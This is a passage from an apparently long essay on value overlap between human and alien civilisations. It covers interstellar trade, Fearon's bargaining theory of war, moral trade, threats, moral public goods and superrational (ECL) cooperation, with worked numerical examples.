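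If subjectivism is true, overlap is difficult because too many questions remain open. Even if a human and a builder both came to believe that only pleasure matters and that more of it is better, they would still have to agree on what pleasure is, which brains or machines produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including kinds that no creature has yet had. They would also need to have reflected in similar ways, giving similar weight to initial intuitions and simple theories, and being willing to move equally far from their starting views. Forethought calls such choices free parameters.

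Suppose there are ten of these choices, and they are independent. If two minds have a 50% chance of agreeing on each, they will agree on all ten about once in a thousand times. If they have a 90% chance of agreeing on each, they will agree on all ten 35% of the time. Forethought has reason to care about complete agreement because it is asking whether people would produce a future close to the best possible, and it thinks small differences could lose most of the value. The explorers may need much less agreement. Two minds that agreed on seven of the ten choices would build different utopias, but each might find a lot to like in the other's.

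### Each person, one species or many

The defender of convergence who imagined the staple lovers thinks Parfit's sort of hope could extend beyond humanity. Reflection often leads people to conclusions they could have defended to their former selves, and thoughtful people with different views can often persuade one another. Human morality may have begun largely as a way to produce more humans, but people who reflect on it now care about much else. Reflection could have three outcomes: each person might end up with different values, humans might agree with one another but not with aliens, or humans might reach something that many evolved minds would also reach, perhaps because those minds too have had to live with others.

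The author's tentative probabilities are 40%, 15% and 45%. Agreement among humans alone gets the lowest probability because it needs a special explanation. The other two outcomes each apply one pattern to every mind, but this one requires human minds to be similar enough to each other, and different enough from all others, for reflection to lead to agreement only among humans.

The figure of 15% looks too low. Humans have a common ancestry, similar brains and similar childhoods, and they all learned to argue from other humans. These similarities could plausibly be why their reflection converges. The walking comparison gives the author some support, since it suggests that starting close together can't keep humans together for ever. But shared habits of reasoning may be what keeps them together, and the builders may not have those habits.

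The author puts the overall chance even higher, at about 75% but without much confidence, that our considered values would match those of a fair share of possible minds. One route to such a match is a grand bargain in which different minds adopt a common aim. A critic replied that minds bargain when they have not converged. The critic is right when it comes to estimating value overlap, because a paperclip maximiser that agrees to make some staples still wants only paperclips.

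### What would change the estimate

New evidence should raise the estimate of overlap only if it is more likely with overlap than without it. Suppose an explorer thinks there is a 95% chance of finding efficient power cables if the builders share many of our values, and a 90% chance if they share none. Finding the cables multiplies her odds of overlap by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Now suppose she finds that the builders devoted enormous resources to sheltering a helpless species that is of no use to them. If she thinks this is ten times as likely with overlap as without it, her odds increase tenfold. The most informative discoveries are of things that took the builders effort or resources and brought them no obvious benefit.

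The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived more than 500 million years ago and had at most a very simple brain. Octopuses have since evolved eyes much like ours, and they explore unfamiliar objects in ways that some biologists describe as play. But most octopuses live alone, and mothers guard their eggs without raising the young. Their behaviour slightly strengthens the case for expecting curiosity on other planets, but weakens the case for expecting every clever animal to care about company. Bees, termites and naked mole rats evolved their colonies separately, so Darwin's example of intelligent beings with the morals of hive bees may not be so remote.

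Computer simulations might eventually provide more cases. Minsky hoped that faster machines would reveal other ideas as isolated as arithmetic, and Heylighen suggests simulating how self-maintaining systems evolve. If concern for strangers kept appearing in simulated societies with very different beginnings, s should rise, provided the programmers had taken care not to build that concern in.

Agreement between human traditions is better evidence of convergence when the traditions had little contact. Confucius in China and Isocrates in Greece both advised people not to do to others what they would resent having done to them, and neither is likely to have borrowed the idea from the other. Their agreement supports convergence among humans, but it is much weaker evidence about how much our values would overlap with those of another species' civilisation, because both men were human.

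The human case is weak evidence of how widely other civilisations share our values. Suppose we start by treating every possible proportion of civilisations that care about strangers as equally likely. We then look at one civilisation chosen at random and find that it does care. Laplace's rule of succession gives a 2/3 chance that the next one will too, but there would still be a 5% chance that the true proportion is below 22%.

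Even this is too generous, because humans were not chosen at random. If only species that care about strangers ever wonder whether aliens do, then any species that asks will find at least one example, itself, however rare such species are, and our own example should not change the estimate. We also chose to ask about concern for strangers because we have it. The builders could have drawn up an equally natural list of traits from their own lives, and we might not have thought of any of them.

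A second species would be far more informative. By Laplace's rule, the chance that the next civilisation cares about strangers would rise to 3/4 if the builders did and fall to 1/2 if they didn't. The builders would also give us evidence about curiosity, fairness, love of the young and every other value on either list, provided the two species had not been in contact long enough to start copying each other.

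## When trade between civilisations with different values pays

If the explorers and the builders learned to talk to each other and found that they shared no terminal preferences, they could still gain a great deal from trade. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* gives the example of environmentalists, who want to preserve natural ecosystems, and utilitarians, who want to spread joy as widely as possible. Because the two groups want different things, they can easily make a deal in which the environmentalists keep the Earth, the utilitarians take the distant galaxies, and both get most of what they want.

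Other differences would also make trade worthwhile. Forethought mentions groups that want star systems with rocky planets, groups that want places close to home, and groups that would rather have something soon than wait. Attitudes to risk can differ too. Nobody can be certain that aliens haven't already settled a distant galaxy, so a cautious group might sell its claim on that galaxy to a bolder group.

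Each side needs to have something the other can use. A paperclip maximiser would have no use for explorers' poetry, but it could use their spare steel. Predicting which offers the other side might accept takes much less knowledge than fully describing its preferences, partly because the explorers can learn from a refusal and make another offer. Each side only has to judge, by its own standards, whether the deal is better than what it would have had otherwise, so nobody has to convert one side's utility into the other's. They also need a way to make sure that both keep the bargain, which is often the hardest part.

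### Four galaxies

Suppose each side owns one hot galaxy and one cold one. Humans can make 3 units of what they value from a hot galaxy and 1 from a cold one. For the builders it is the other way round. If each side keeps its own galaxies, it gets 3 + 1 = 4 units. If the humans swap their cold galaxy for the builders' hot one, each side gets 3 + 3 = 6. Neither has to approve of what the other makes, or even know what it is. Nobody has to move a galaxy either, since they are exchanging only the right to use it. (Civilisations too far apart to use each other's territory might still trade information.)

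Now suppose that both sides get 2 units from any galaxy, hot or cold. Each has 4 units before a swap and 4 after it, so they have no reason to trade. Civilisations with similar values can therefore be poor trading partners. In one of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob both care about worship, but they worship different deities, while Claudia mostly cares about the environment. Annie and Bob would each probably gain more by trading with Claudia than with each other, even though they seem to have more in common. A temple can stand in a protected forest, but Annie and Bob agree that nobody can worship both deities at once.

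People can cooperate more easily when they just want a thing to exist than when each wants it for themselves. The rival coin collectors, for example, could help each other if each only wanted every Caesar coin to be in a museum.

So far neither side has minded what the other makes. Suppose the yields are 3 and 1 again, but every unit that one side makes costs the other side c units. If they keep their own galaxies, each side ends up with 4 − 4c. If they swap, each ends up with 6 − 6c. The swap therefore changes each side's total by

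(6 − 6c) − (4 − 4c) = 2(1 − c)

which is a gain only if c is below 1. If c is above 1, the swap hurts both sides, because it makes each of them better at producing something the other hates. They would both do best by agreeing to build nothing.

| What each side cares about | Each keeps its own galaxies | They swap | They build nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Different things, indifferent to the other's | 4 | 6 | 0 |
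| Equal yields from every galaxy | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Different things, c = 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Different things, c = 1.5 | −2 | −3 | 0 |

Without an agreement, the humans gain 4 units by using their own galaxies, whatever the builders do, and the harm falls on the builders. The builders are in the same position, so both sides build and end up with −2 each. An agreement to build nothing would be worth 2 units to each side, as much as the swap was worth when they were indifferent to each other's work. So civilisations that find each other's work repulsive can have good reason to bargain. The hopeless case is c = 1, where any gain to one side from the galaxies is an equal loss to the other.

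### Why a deal usually beats a war

The builders might prefer to take the humans' galaxies by force. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states ever fight when they could agree on a division beforehand and avoid the losses of fighting.

Suppose 100 galaxies are in dispute, each side has an even chance of winning them all, and a war would cost each side the equivalent of 10 galaxies. War is then worth

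0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40

galaxies to each. The humans would prefer any peaceful share above 40, and so would the builders. Both therefore do better than fighting if the humans get anything between 40 and 60. Fearon calls this the bargaining range. Its width is the sum of the two sides' costs of war, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. The two sides don't need to have any values in common for the range to exist.

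Fearon's argument assumes that neither side likes to gamble with what is at stake and that the two sides can divide it. Some stakes are hard to divide, such as the throne of Spain, the immediate issue in the Franco-Prussian war. But rivals can sometimes take turns or draw lots, and Mafia dons have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Fearon accepts that an indivisible stake could in theory leave no peaceful bargain. Powell (2006) argues that the bargaining range exists even then. Two civilisations with an even chance of winning a war over a single holy star could toss a coin for it and avoid the losses from fighting, provided the winner could trust the loser to hand it over.

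### How bargains fail

If both sides are certain they would win, each expects war to bring it 100 − 10 = 90 galaxies, and no division of 100 gives both 90. With these costs, they can find a deal only if their estimates of their own chances of winning total less than 120%. They could compare what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get a better share.

Fearon thinks this helps to explain the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russia's leaders believed they could almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at 50% if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its own army had improved. It had also repeatedly offered to compromise. But Russia had no reason to believe Japan if it simply said its army was good, and revealing how it planned to win might have ruined the plan. Separate civilisations could find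 it even harder to judge each other's strength. If they were 50 light years apart, their news of each other would always be at least 50 years old.

Two sides that know each other's strength perfectly may still be unable to trust each other. Fearon imagines two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other's promise to leave him alone. Fear of retaliation often makes people keep their promises when they expect to deal with each other again, but it doesn't work here because the gunslinger who is betrayed would be dead.

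The same problem can destroy the bargain over the galaxies. Suppose that whichever side attacks first has a 65% chance of winning. Attacking first is then worth 0.65 × 100 − 10 = 55 galaxies to either side, and no split of the 100 gives both sides 55. Both would still prefer an even split to a war in which they attacked simultaneously, but neither could trust the other to respect the split.

Shifts in power cause a similar difficulty. Suppose the two sides are equal now, but the builders are growing and will have a 90% chance of winning a war a century from now. By then war would be worth 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0 to the humans, so the builders could demand nearly everything. The humans might attack now, while they still have an even chance. The builders would gladly promise to keep sharing equally, but nobody could make them do so. Fearon points out that the declining side fears the peace it would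 later have to accept more than a later attack. The builders could reassure the humans by giving up some of the sources of their growing strength. Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power cause bargaining to fail in several cases like these.

Even a bargain that both sides keep can be very bad for the weaker side. If the builders were certain to win a war and would lose only one galaxy by fighting it, they would refuse any share below 99 of the 100 galaxies. The humans might prefer one galaxy to none, but it would be odd to call this a success for trade. If the builders would lose nothing by fighting, they would have no reason to leave the humans even one galaxy.

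### Ant-people and universalists

Soares imagines humans trading with ant-people who would, given the chance, kill us and lay eggs in our corpses without remorse. They trade only because we are well defended and have a treaty backed by force. The humans in his story are fond of them anyway and make cartoons in which ant-people discover the meaning of friendship. The ant-people reply that evolution never gave them the feelings humans imagine they have.

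This trade could be as profitable as trade between friends. It would last only until the ant-people found a way to win at little loss to themselves, and human affection would not prevent that. Soares doesn't expect them to find one, because he thinks spacefaring civilisations will have reached the limits of technology by the time they meet, and neither will be able to destroy the other at little loss to itself. If he is right, neither side needs to worry that the other will soon invent a better weapon, though one side could still own many more galaxies.

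Contact in the near future would be much less equal. In *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (2011), Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman observe that humans have had radio for only about a century. Any species that could reach us would almost certainly be more advanced, so that species would probably decide how contact went.

Baum and colleagues distinguish selfish aliens, who value only their own lives and welfare, from universalist aliens, who value life and welfare wherever they occur. Selfish aliens might attack us for our resources. Universalists would have no bias against us, but they might still destroy us if they could use our resources to produce more of what they value. They might also decide that our rapid expansion threatened other civilisations, and attack before we became harder to stop.

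Selfish aliens could be easier to trade with than universalists in one respect, because they don't mind what we do with our own galaxies. Universalists care what happens everywhere, so if their values differ from ours, they may regard whatever we build as a loss. But selfish aliens will stop trading once they would gain more by stealing. Universalists who value human lives would have a reason to leave us alone even then, unless they thought they could replace us with something better.

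### Trading over right and wrong

Civilisations with different moral views can also trade to make the world better by their own standards. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) gives the example of two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because she cares about animal suffering. Paul eats meat but gives 10% of his income to help people in poor countries. Victoria agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if Paul becomes a vegetarian. He still doesn't think animals matter morally, but in exchange for a small inconvenience, he gets several hundred dollars a year sent to the poor. She roughly doubles her impact on animal suffering at a modest cost.

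Moral trade is possible even when two people want opposite things. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca and Christopher each plan to give $1,000 to a campaign on gun control, Rebecca against it and Christopher for it. If the campaigns are equally effective, the two gifts cancel out. This is the hopeless case of the galaxies, where c = 1, except that Rebecca and Christopher can spend their money on something they both value. They agree to give the $2,000 to the charity Oxfam instead.

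The deal can still work if the two disagree somewhat about the facts. Suppose each thinks their own campaign is twice as effective as the other's. Rebecca then expects the two gifts together to do as much for her cause as $500 given to her side alone. She should still prefer that the $2,000 go to Oxfam if she thinks a dollar does more than a quarter as much good there as in her campaign.

Victoria and Paul trust each other enough to check only once a year that the other is keeping the deal. Jeff Kaufman's post *Counterfactual Trust* (2014) distinguishes "factual trust", which is confidence that the other person will do what they promised, from counterfactual trust, which is confidence that they wouldn't have done it anyway. If Paul had already been planning to give up meat, Victoria's money did nothing for animals. Explorers who could barely predict the builders' behaviour would find it very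 hard to judge what the builders would have done without a deal.

Soares describes a case in which humans might want to make a moral trade with the ant-people, who are about to exterminate the Fuzzies, a small species on a planet in their territory. Soares thinks the humans should trade for the Fuzzies' safety rather than fight, because war is an inefficient way to settle conflicts. The humans shouldn't care any less about the Fuzzies for the sake of compromise. The ant-people needn't see the point of protecting the Fuzzies, but they will have learned that humans are willing to trade for it.

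### Threats

If Rebecca had never meant to give money to the gun campaign, and had said she would only to get Christopher to pay her not to, that would be close to extortion. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so she threatens to mistreat a great many of them unless he gives her resources. Whether or not he pays, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed, whereas an honest trade could leave him glad they had met.

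The ant-people could make the same kind of threat. Once the humans have paid to keep one planet of Fuzzies safe, the ant-people have a reason to breed more Fuzzies and threaten those too. A civilisation that understands what another values can make better offers, but also more effective threats. The explorers might therefore want to hide what they care about most, though they would then miss some good trades.

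Threats could do great damage even if few are carried out. Forethought points out that on many moral views bad things count for more than good ones, and that bad things may also take fewer resources to produce. Suppose 99 galaxies out of 100 each contain 1 unit of good, and the last, used to carry out a threat, contains 100 units of harm. The total is 99 − 100 = −1, so the region as a whole is worse than an empty one.

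Civilisations that refuse on principle to threaten others could lose most of their resources to ones that make threats. A shared legal system might prevent this, but Forethought doubts that every group would accept one or that it would be stable. In 2018 the researcher Tobias Baumann suggested defending against threats by acquiring an extra aversion to something harmless, such as platinum spheres of one exact diameter. Threateners could then threaten to make the spheres, and nobody would suffer if they did. The new aversion would have to be strong enough to make the spheres at least as attractive a target for threats as the old values.

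### When a shared preference pays

Apart from the gift to Oxfam, two civilisations could make all these bargains without wanting any of the same things for their own sake. But the gains from trade between two parties can be quite small. Swapping hot and cold galaxies raised each side's total from 4 to 6, and even taking all four galaxies would have given one side only 8. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) notes that if two people each own a galaxy, and each values every extra galaxy as much as the last, trade can at best double what each of them gets.

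With many parties, a weak preference that they all share can produce much larger gains. Forethought imagines a million people who each own a galaxy. Each owner can fill hers with simulations of herself, which nobody else values, or with something that everyone values a little, such as civilisations of happy people. Let a galaxy of her own simulations be worth 1 to her, and a galaxy of happy people, wherever it is, be worth 0.001. If everyone acts alone, they all choose simulations and each gets 1. If they all agree to fill their galaxies with happy people, each gets

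1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000

so everyone is a thousand times better off by her own standards, even though she cares a thousand times more about her simulations. Forethought calls the happy civilisations a moral public good, because many people want them to exist for moral reasons and benefit from their existence whether or not they helped to pay.

The owners would find this agreement hard to keep. If everyone else keeps it, an owner who fills her galaxy with simulations gets

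1 + 999,999 × 0.001 ≈ 1,001

and does slightly better than the people who kept their word. Governments deal with this temptation by taxing people. Forethought considered voluntary contracts and found problems with all of them. A contract that requires every owner to sign collapses if one refuses. If it requires only 90% of them, each can hope that enough others will sign without her. People who could alter their own minds might even stop caring about the happy civilisations so that nobody would ask them to contribute. (Forethought thinks that cooperation without contact, between agents who reason alike, would avoid this problem.) Separate civilisations would have no government to tax them, just as the gunslingers had no sheriff.

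Whether an owner gains from the agreement also depends heavily on the number of parties. She gains only if the number of parties, multiplied by the value she puts on the shared good relative to her own projects, is greater than 1. If that value is 0.001, the agreement needs more than a thousand parties. If the explorers and the builders each act as a single party, there are only two, so each gains only if it values the shared good more than half as much as its own projects. That would require far more value overlap than an ordinary trade, and would at most double what each side gets.

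If humans decide as individuals, there are many more parties, but they might prefer to exclude the builders. Forethought notes that someone who values her nation's benefit 100 times as much as the general good would rather make an agreement with a billion fellow nationalists than with 10 billion people worldwide. Humans could likewise do better by funding something that only humans value. If all parties had identical values, they would pursue the same goals without a bargain.

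Forethought acknowledges that the argument depends on people's preferences. Many people today seem to give a fairly fixed share of their income to good causes, however much good each dollar would do, so they would not give more under an agreement that multiplied the effect of their money. People might also share a preference for something bad, such as punishing wrongdoers too harshly, and working together would help them get more of it.

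### Bargains over the values themselves

In ordinary trade, each side changes its behaviour but keeps its values. Yudkowsky's novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) is about a bargain that would change each side's values. A human ship meets two alien species. The Babyeaters believe it is supremely good to eat most of their own children, who are conscious and suffer terribly. The Super Happy People have abolished pain among themselves and can't tolerate it anywhere else. They are far more advanced than humans or the Babyeaters.

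The Super Happy People propose a compromise. They would alter the Babyeaters so that the children they ate were not yet conscious. Humans would lose the capacity for pain, embarrassment and heartbreak. In return, the Super Happy People would adopt some of both other species' values, and they and the humans would begin to eat infants that were not yet conscious. In one of the story's two endings, the Super Happy People transform humanity. In the other, the crew blow up an inhabited star system to cut the only route to the other human worlds.

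These three species are like civilisations with a high c, since each is horrified by something that another does. The proposal would make their future selves much less horrified by one another, and perhaps nobody would regret it afterwards. But the humans have to judge the offer by the values they have now. They don't want to eat infants, and knowing that they would enjoy it later doesn't comfort them. The Super Happy People at least offer to change themselves too, though they are strong enough to have refused.

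Agreeing to adopt shared values could appeal even to minds that cared nothing for each other. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser would each prefer half the available steel to a war, but neither trusts the other to keep to an even split. They could agree to be rebuilt so that both wanted equal numbers of paperclips and staples. By its original standards, each would do about as well as under the even split, and neither would have a reason to cheat afterwards. But each would first have to verify that the other had really changed. Behaviour alone wouldn't be enough evidence, because a paperclip maximiser that was only pretending would make staples just as diligently until it was strong enough to stop.

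## Cooperation between civilisations that never meet

The explorers and the builders could trade because they could meet, or at least exchange messages. Most civilisations probably can't do either, because the expansion of space keeps them permanently out of one another's reach. Some researchers think civilisations this far apart could still cooperate, because similar reasoners are likely to reach the same decision. They call this superrational cooperation, or evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

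### Playing against near-copies

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "superrationality" in 1983, after trying out a game on his friends. In Oesterheld's (2017) version of the game, from *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, twenty people each get a letter and must answer C (cooperate) or D (defect) without talking to one another. Answering C adds $2 to each other player's winnings, and answering D adds $5 to the player's own. Each player cares only about her own money.

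The game is a prisoner's dilemma with twenty players. Each player wins 19 × $2 = $38 if all twenty cooperate, but only $5 if all defect. Yet a player is $5 better off defecting whatever the others do, so defecting is the rational choice in standard game theory.

Now suppose that the other nineteen are exact copies of her, in exactly her circumstances. Her answer doesn't cause theirs, but they will all answer as she does, so she can only win $38 or $5. Near-copies will very probably answer as she does too, even if one is better at basketball and another received the letter in a different typeface. She can infer less about their answers from her own if they think differently about games like this one.

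Hofstadter compared the players to schoolchildren dividing 507 by 13. The children don't choose the answer, and all who work it out properly get 39. But of the twenty friends who played, fourteen defected, and one of the six cooperators said he didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector.

Oesterheld thinks superrationality seldom matters on Earth, partly because people usually know too much about one another. In one of his variations, a postal worker with an almost perfect record tells a player that 18 of the other 19 will defect. She now learns almost nothing new about their answers from her own, so she may as well defect. Civilisations beyond our reach are different because we can't get such information about them.

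### Which decision theories accept the argument

Causal decision theorists judge an act by what it causes. Since no player's letter affects another's, they defect, even against exact copies of themselves. Evidential decision theorists judge an act by how well things are likely to go given that they do it, so they cooperate if the other players are similar enough. Supporters of several newer theories, including functional, timeless and updateless decision theory, would also cooperate with copies. Roughly, they treat a decision as the result of a procedure that all the copies carry out.

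The usual test case is Newcomb's problem. You can take a closed box alone or together with a second box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that you would leave the second box behind. Causal decision theorists take both boxes, because the money is already there or not, and evidential decision theorists take only the closed one. Oesterheld cites a survey in which about 30% of professional philosophers favoured taking both boxes and about 20% favoured taking one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to take both. Oesterheld finds the case against causal decision theory much stronger than the case for it, but many specialists disagree with him.

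Critics often object to superrationality with an example in which a gene makes people chew gum and also gives them throat abscesses, although chewing gum protects against the abscesses. Someone who gave up gum because chewers so often die of abscesses would be making a mistake, and the critics say that superrational players make the same one. Oesterheld replies that the two correlations differ in kind. The gene influences the choice from outside, whereas similar reasoners choose alike because they are working through the same argument. Several decision theories recommend both cooperating with near-copies and chewing the gum.

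No experiment could settle the dispute. If a player cooperates with her copies and wins $38, a causal decision theorist will say that the copies would have cooperated anyway, so she could have won $43 by defecting.

A causal decision theorist who expected someone to copy her tonight would commit herself now to cooperating tomorrow, because the commitment would cause her copies to cooperate too. But she can't cause a civilisation that already exists beyond her reach to do anything, so she has no such reason to cooperate with it. (If the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is right, the world keeps splitting into branches that contain near-copies of her, and she could commit herself to cooperating with those.)

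### From twenty players to distant civilisations

Oesterheld's extension requires a universe large enough to contain many reasoners who think about these problems roughly as we do. Imagine someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little of it remains. She could reduce it slightly further, which is worth 1 unit to her, or create a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 units to reasoners elsewhere who value them. Far away, an art lover may live in a world with plenty of art and a great deal of suffering that she could easily relieve. If the two reason alike, each one's decision to help is evidence that the other will help too.

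The link between any two reasoners can be very weak. Suppose that by cooperating, we make each of a billion similar reasoners 1% more likely to cooperate. We should then expect 10 million more of them to cooperate, even if 99.99% of all the agents in the universe have never heard of the idea.

The civilisation we help doesn't have to be able to help us. In Oesterheld's "donation ladder", each player on a long list can keep $2 or give $5 to the next player down. Nobody can repay the player above. But a player who doesn't know her place on the list can reason that the player above her will probably decide as she does, so she gives. If the players know their places, the first knows that nobody is above her and keeps her $2. The second can foresee this and keeps hers, and the players below may all reason the same way.

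To work out when helping pays, Oesterheld assumes that n civilisations always make the same decision. Each can produce a benefit b_u for itself, or a benefit b_other for each of k civilisations picked at random from the n. If they all help, any one of them has a k/n chance of being among those that a given civilisation picks, so it expects to receive

n × (k/n) × b_other = k × b_other

Helping is therefore better if

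k × b_other > b_u

If a civilisation can either have 10 units for itself or give 12 to another civilisation, it should give, because it can expect to receive 12 in return. On these assumptions, it should not prioritise its own values over those of the others.

The inequality takes for granted that the helper knows what the other side wants. Suppose instead that every civilisation has a chance q of guessing correctly and that a wrong guess is worth nothing to anyone. Helping one other then brings an expected 12q, which is more than 10 only if

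q > 10/12 ≈ 0.83

That is a lot of confidence to have about a species nobody has observed. If a wrong guess did 12 units of harm, q would have to be above 0.92. If a wrong guess did no harm and the same effort could give 12 units of benefit to each of three other civilisations, q would only have to be above 0.28. Civilisations that know little about one another therefore do best to produce things that many different minds would want.

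Imperfect correlation also raises the threshold. For two players, Oesterheld shows that helping pays only if

b_other > b_u / (P(C|C) − P(C|D))

where P(C|C) is the chance that the other cooperates if I do, and P(C|D) the chance that it cooperates if I don't. If each is 80% likely to do whatever the other does, the bottom line is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Giving up 10 units then makes sense only if the other side gains more than 16.7, so an offer of 12 would fail even if both knew each other's values perfectly.

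### What the other side has to be like

Oesterheld lists five conditions that a civilisation must meet before anyone can usefully cooperate with it in this way. One is that it cares about how things turn out, and not only about its own conduct or states of mind. Nobody in another galaxy can help a woman whose only moral aim is never to lie herself. But most people who avoid lying also dislike it when others lie, so distant strangers can help them by being honest. Strict indifference to consequences seems rare among humans. In the survey of philosophers, fewer than a quarter called themselves consequentialists, but 68% would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five.

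The other side must also care about places it will never see. People's wishes for such places can differ from their wishes for home. Oesterheld expects that many supporters of legal cannabis would be uneasy if their own daughter used it. A distant civilisation that wanted to please them should consider what they want for strangers rather than their feelings about their daughter, whom it can't affect.

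Paul Bain and colleagues asked people to imagine society in 2050 after various changes, such as legal marijuana or many more atheists. People tended to support a change if they thought it would make future people more caring and moral. Its expected effects on crime or technology mattered much less consistently. If humans feel the same way about aliens, builders who wanted to please us should perhaps try to be kind to one another. Oesterheld treats the finding as tentative, and nobody has tested whether it applies to aliens.

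Each side must be able to guess roughly what the other values, but neither needs a full description, just as people can help their friends without one. Oesterheld suggests starting from human values and asking which of them biological and cultural evolution tend to produce anywhere. Few extraterrestrials will care about the United States, for example, but he is reasonably confident that many care about satisfying the preferences of at least some others.

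Knowing what a civilisation wants is no use if we can't provide it. Oesterheld imagines the Namuhs, a brilliant species in a part of the multiverse with slightly different laws of physics. They have art, humour and advanced research on decision theory, and they think about superrational cooperation more readily than we do. But they care only about Namuhs. No Namuh could survive under our physics, and they don't care about simulated ones, so we can do nothing for them. If they cared about every conscious creature, and humans counted, we could help them by treating one another well.

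His advanced math maximisers are easier to sympathise with. They want interesting new mathematical knowledge to exist, and once one of them knows a result, rediscovering it elsewhere adds nothing. They are also the best mathematicians anywhere, so they have probably found, or soon will find, anything we could discover. A human mathematician might fully understand their values and still have nothing to offer them.

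Finally, the two sides' interests must not be directly opposed. In another of Oesterheld's cases, a queen who wants only paperclips rules one universe and a king who wants only staples rules another. Each has a hundred tons of steel, and they make decisions in the same way. If each turned half the steel into what the other wanted, the queen would have no net gain, because she would lose fifty tons of paperclips in her own universe and gain fifty in the king's. If production became more efficient as it grew, splitting the steel would leave both worse off than if each had made only one product. The paperclip and staple maximisers who considered merging their values had a war to avoid, but these monarchs don't, because they can't reach each other.

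The queen and the king could gain if her steel happened to be better for staples and his for paperclips, as with the hot and cold galaxies. Oesterheld thinks such differences are common and purely opposed interests are rare. Many goals are also compatible; for example, the same people can be both happy and virtuous.

### Two maps of value space

How much harm a bad guess does depends on which values other minds hold. Oesterheld imagines two maps on which every point is a possible set of values and similar values lie close together. On one map, the values that anyone holds form small clusters with wide gaps between them. A civilisation that aims for a cluster and narrowly misses makes something nobody wants. This would be a serious problem if values are fragile, meaning that leaving out one small part can ruin the result, as Yudkowsky believes is true of human values.

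On the other map, the values that minds hold fill one compact region, more densely in some places than in others. A civilisation that misses its target there will usually benefit somebody else. Return to the choice between 10 units for oneself and 12 for another. If a miss is worth nothing, q must be above 0.83. If a miss gives 9 units to some other cooperator, helping pays when

12q + 9(1 − q) > 10

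which requires only that q be above 1/3. An ordinary customer who received someone else's order would want her money back. In superrational cooperation, it is enough that some cooperator benefits.

Oesterheld doesn't claim to know which map of values is right. He expects human values to cluster around religions, nations and political camps, but thinks the clusters are partly accidents of history. If things had gone slightly differently, the Bible might have told people to fast during Ramadan, and in a large enough universe some version of it does. This is a reasonable argument that the values of other human-like species fill the gaps between human clusters. It gives us much less reason to think that any species has values between ours and those of the Pebblesorters, whose history has so little in common with ours.

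Some critics say that we will never know enough about alien values to devote any resources to them. Oesterheld answers that we don't know how common our own values are either. We might have some excuse for thinking our values typical if everyone on Earth agreed on them, but people don't. This is a good reason not to assume that many distant cooperators share our values. But we still know how to satisfy our own values far better than those of strangers, and the low q for strangers remains a reason to devote more resources to the values we understand.

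### A compromise that nobody can negotiate

When every civilisation faces the same choice, each can ask which option would be best if they all took it. Real civilisations would have different resources and opportunities, so Oesterheld proposes that they all adopt the same compromise utility function, u*, and that each maximise it in its own part of the universe.

He takes its form from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that each party's preferences fit a utility function, and so do those of the compromise. Suppose also that whenever every party likes one prospect at least as much as another, the compromise ranks it at least as high. Then the compromise must be equivalent to a weighted sum of the parties' utilities,

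u* = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ

for some set of weights, none of them negative. If each party's utility is just the total of what it values in each place, then u* is such a total too, and each civilisation can do its share without knowing what the others are doing. This fails for a mind that wants one proof of a certain theorem to exist somewhere and has no use for a second, because the value of finding a proof then depends on whether someone else already has.

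Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights, and even allows a civilisation to put all the weight on itself. Oesterheld argues for impartial weights. If every civilisation counts its own utility one and a half times, each will value 10 units for itself at 15 and refuse to give them up so that another can gain 12. Since all of them refuse, each ends up with 10 instead of 12. Oesterheld is only moderately confident that biased weights always waste gains in this way, and has no general proof. A player called Dennis also can't exempt only himself with the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis", because others who reason as he does will exempt themselves too.

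Even equal weights mean little until the parties have a common unit. Multiplying a utility function by 100 changes none of its owner's choices but gives it a hundred times the influence in a sum. One remedy is to rescale every function so that its worst outcome scores 0 and its best scores 1. Oesterheld objects that this can be very unfair. Suppose one civilisation wants something that is hardly ever attainable and barely cares about anything else, while another divides all outcomes into good and bad. In almost every decision, the second has a whole unit at stake and the first has a tiny fraction of one, so the first might be better off not joining. Oesterheld would prefer weights that give every party the same gain from joining, and suggests rescaling each function by how much its scores typically vary.

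Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, treats the problem as a bargain between parties who are unsure of one another's values and circumstances. He shows that they must all maximise the same weighted sum of their utilities to reach an outcome that can't be improved for one party without making another worse off. But he argues against choosing the compromise by rescaling those utilities. He thinks the parties might settle on the Nash bargaining solution, which is the outcome with the largest product of the parties' gains over having no agreement.

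For example, suppose one plan gains humans 5 units of utility and the builders 1, and another gains each of them 2.5. The first has the larger sum, 6 against 5, but the second has the larger product, 6.25 against 5. If we measure the builders' utility in units a hundredth of the size, the second plan now has the larger sum, 252.5 against 105, and still has the larger product, 625 against 500. Civilisations that can't agree on units could therefore all choose the same plan by comparing products, provided each knew roughly what the others stood to gain. Treutlein also finds, in several simple examples, that the gains from cooperating shrink as a party becomes less sure that the other exists.

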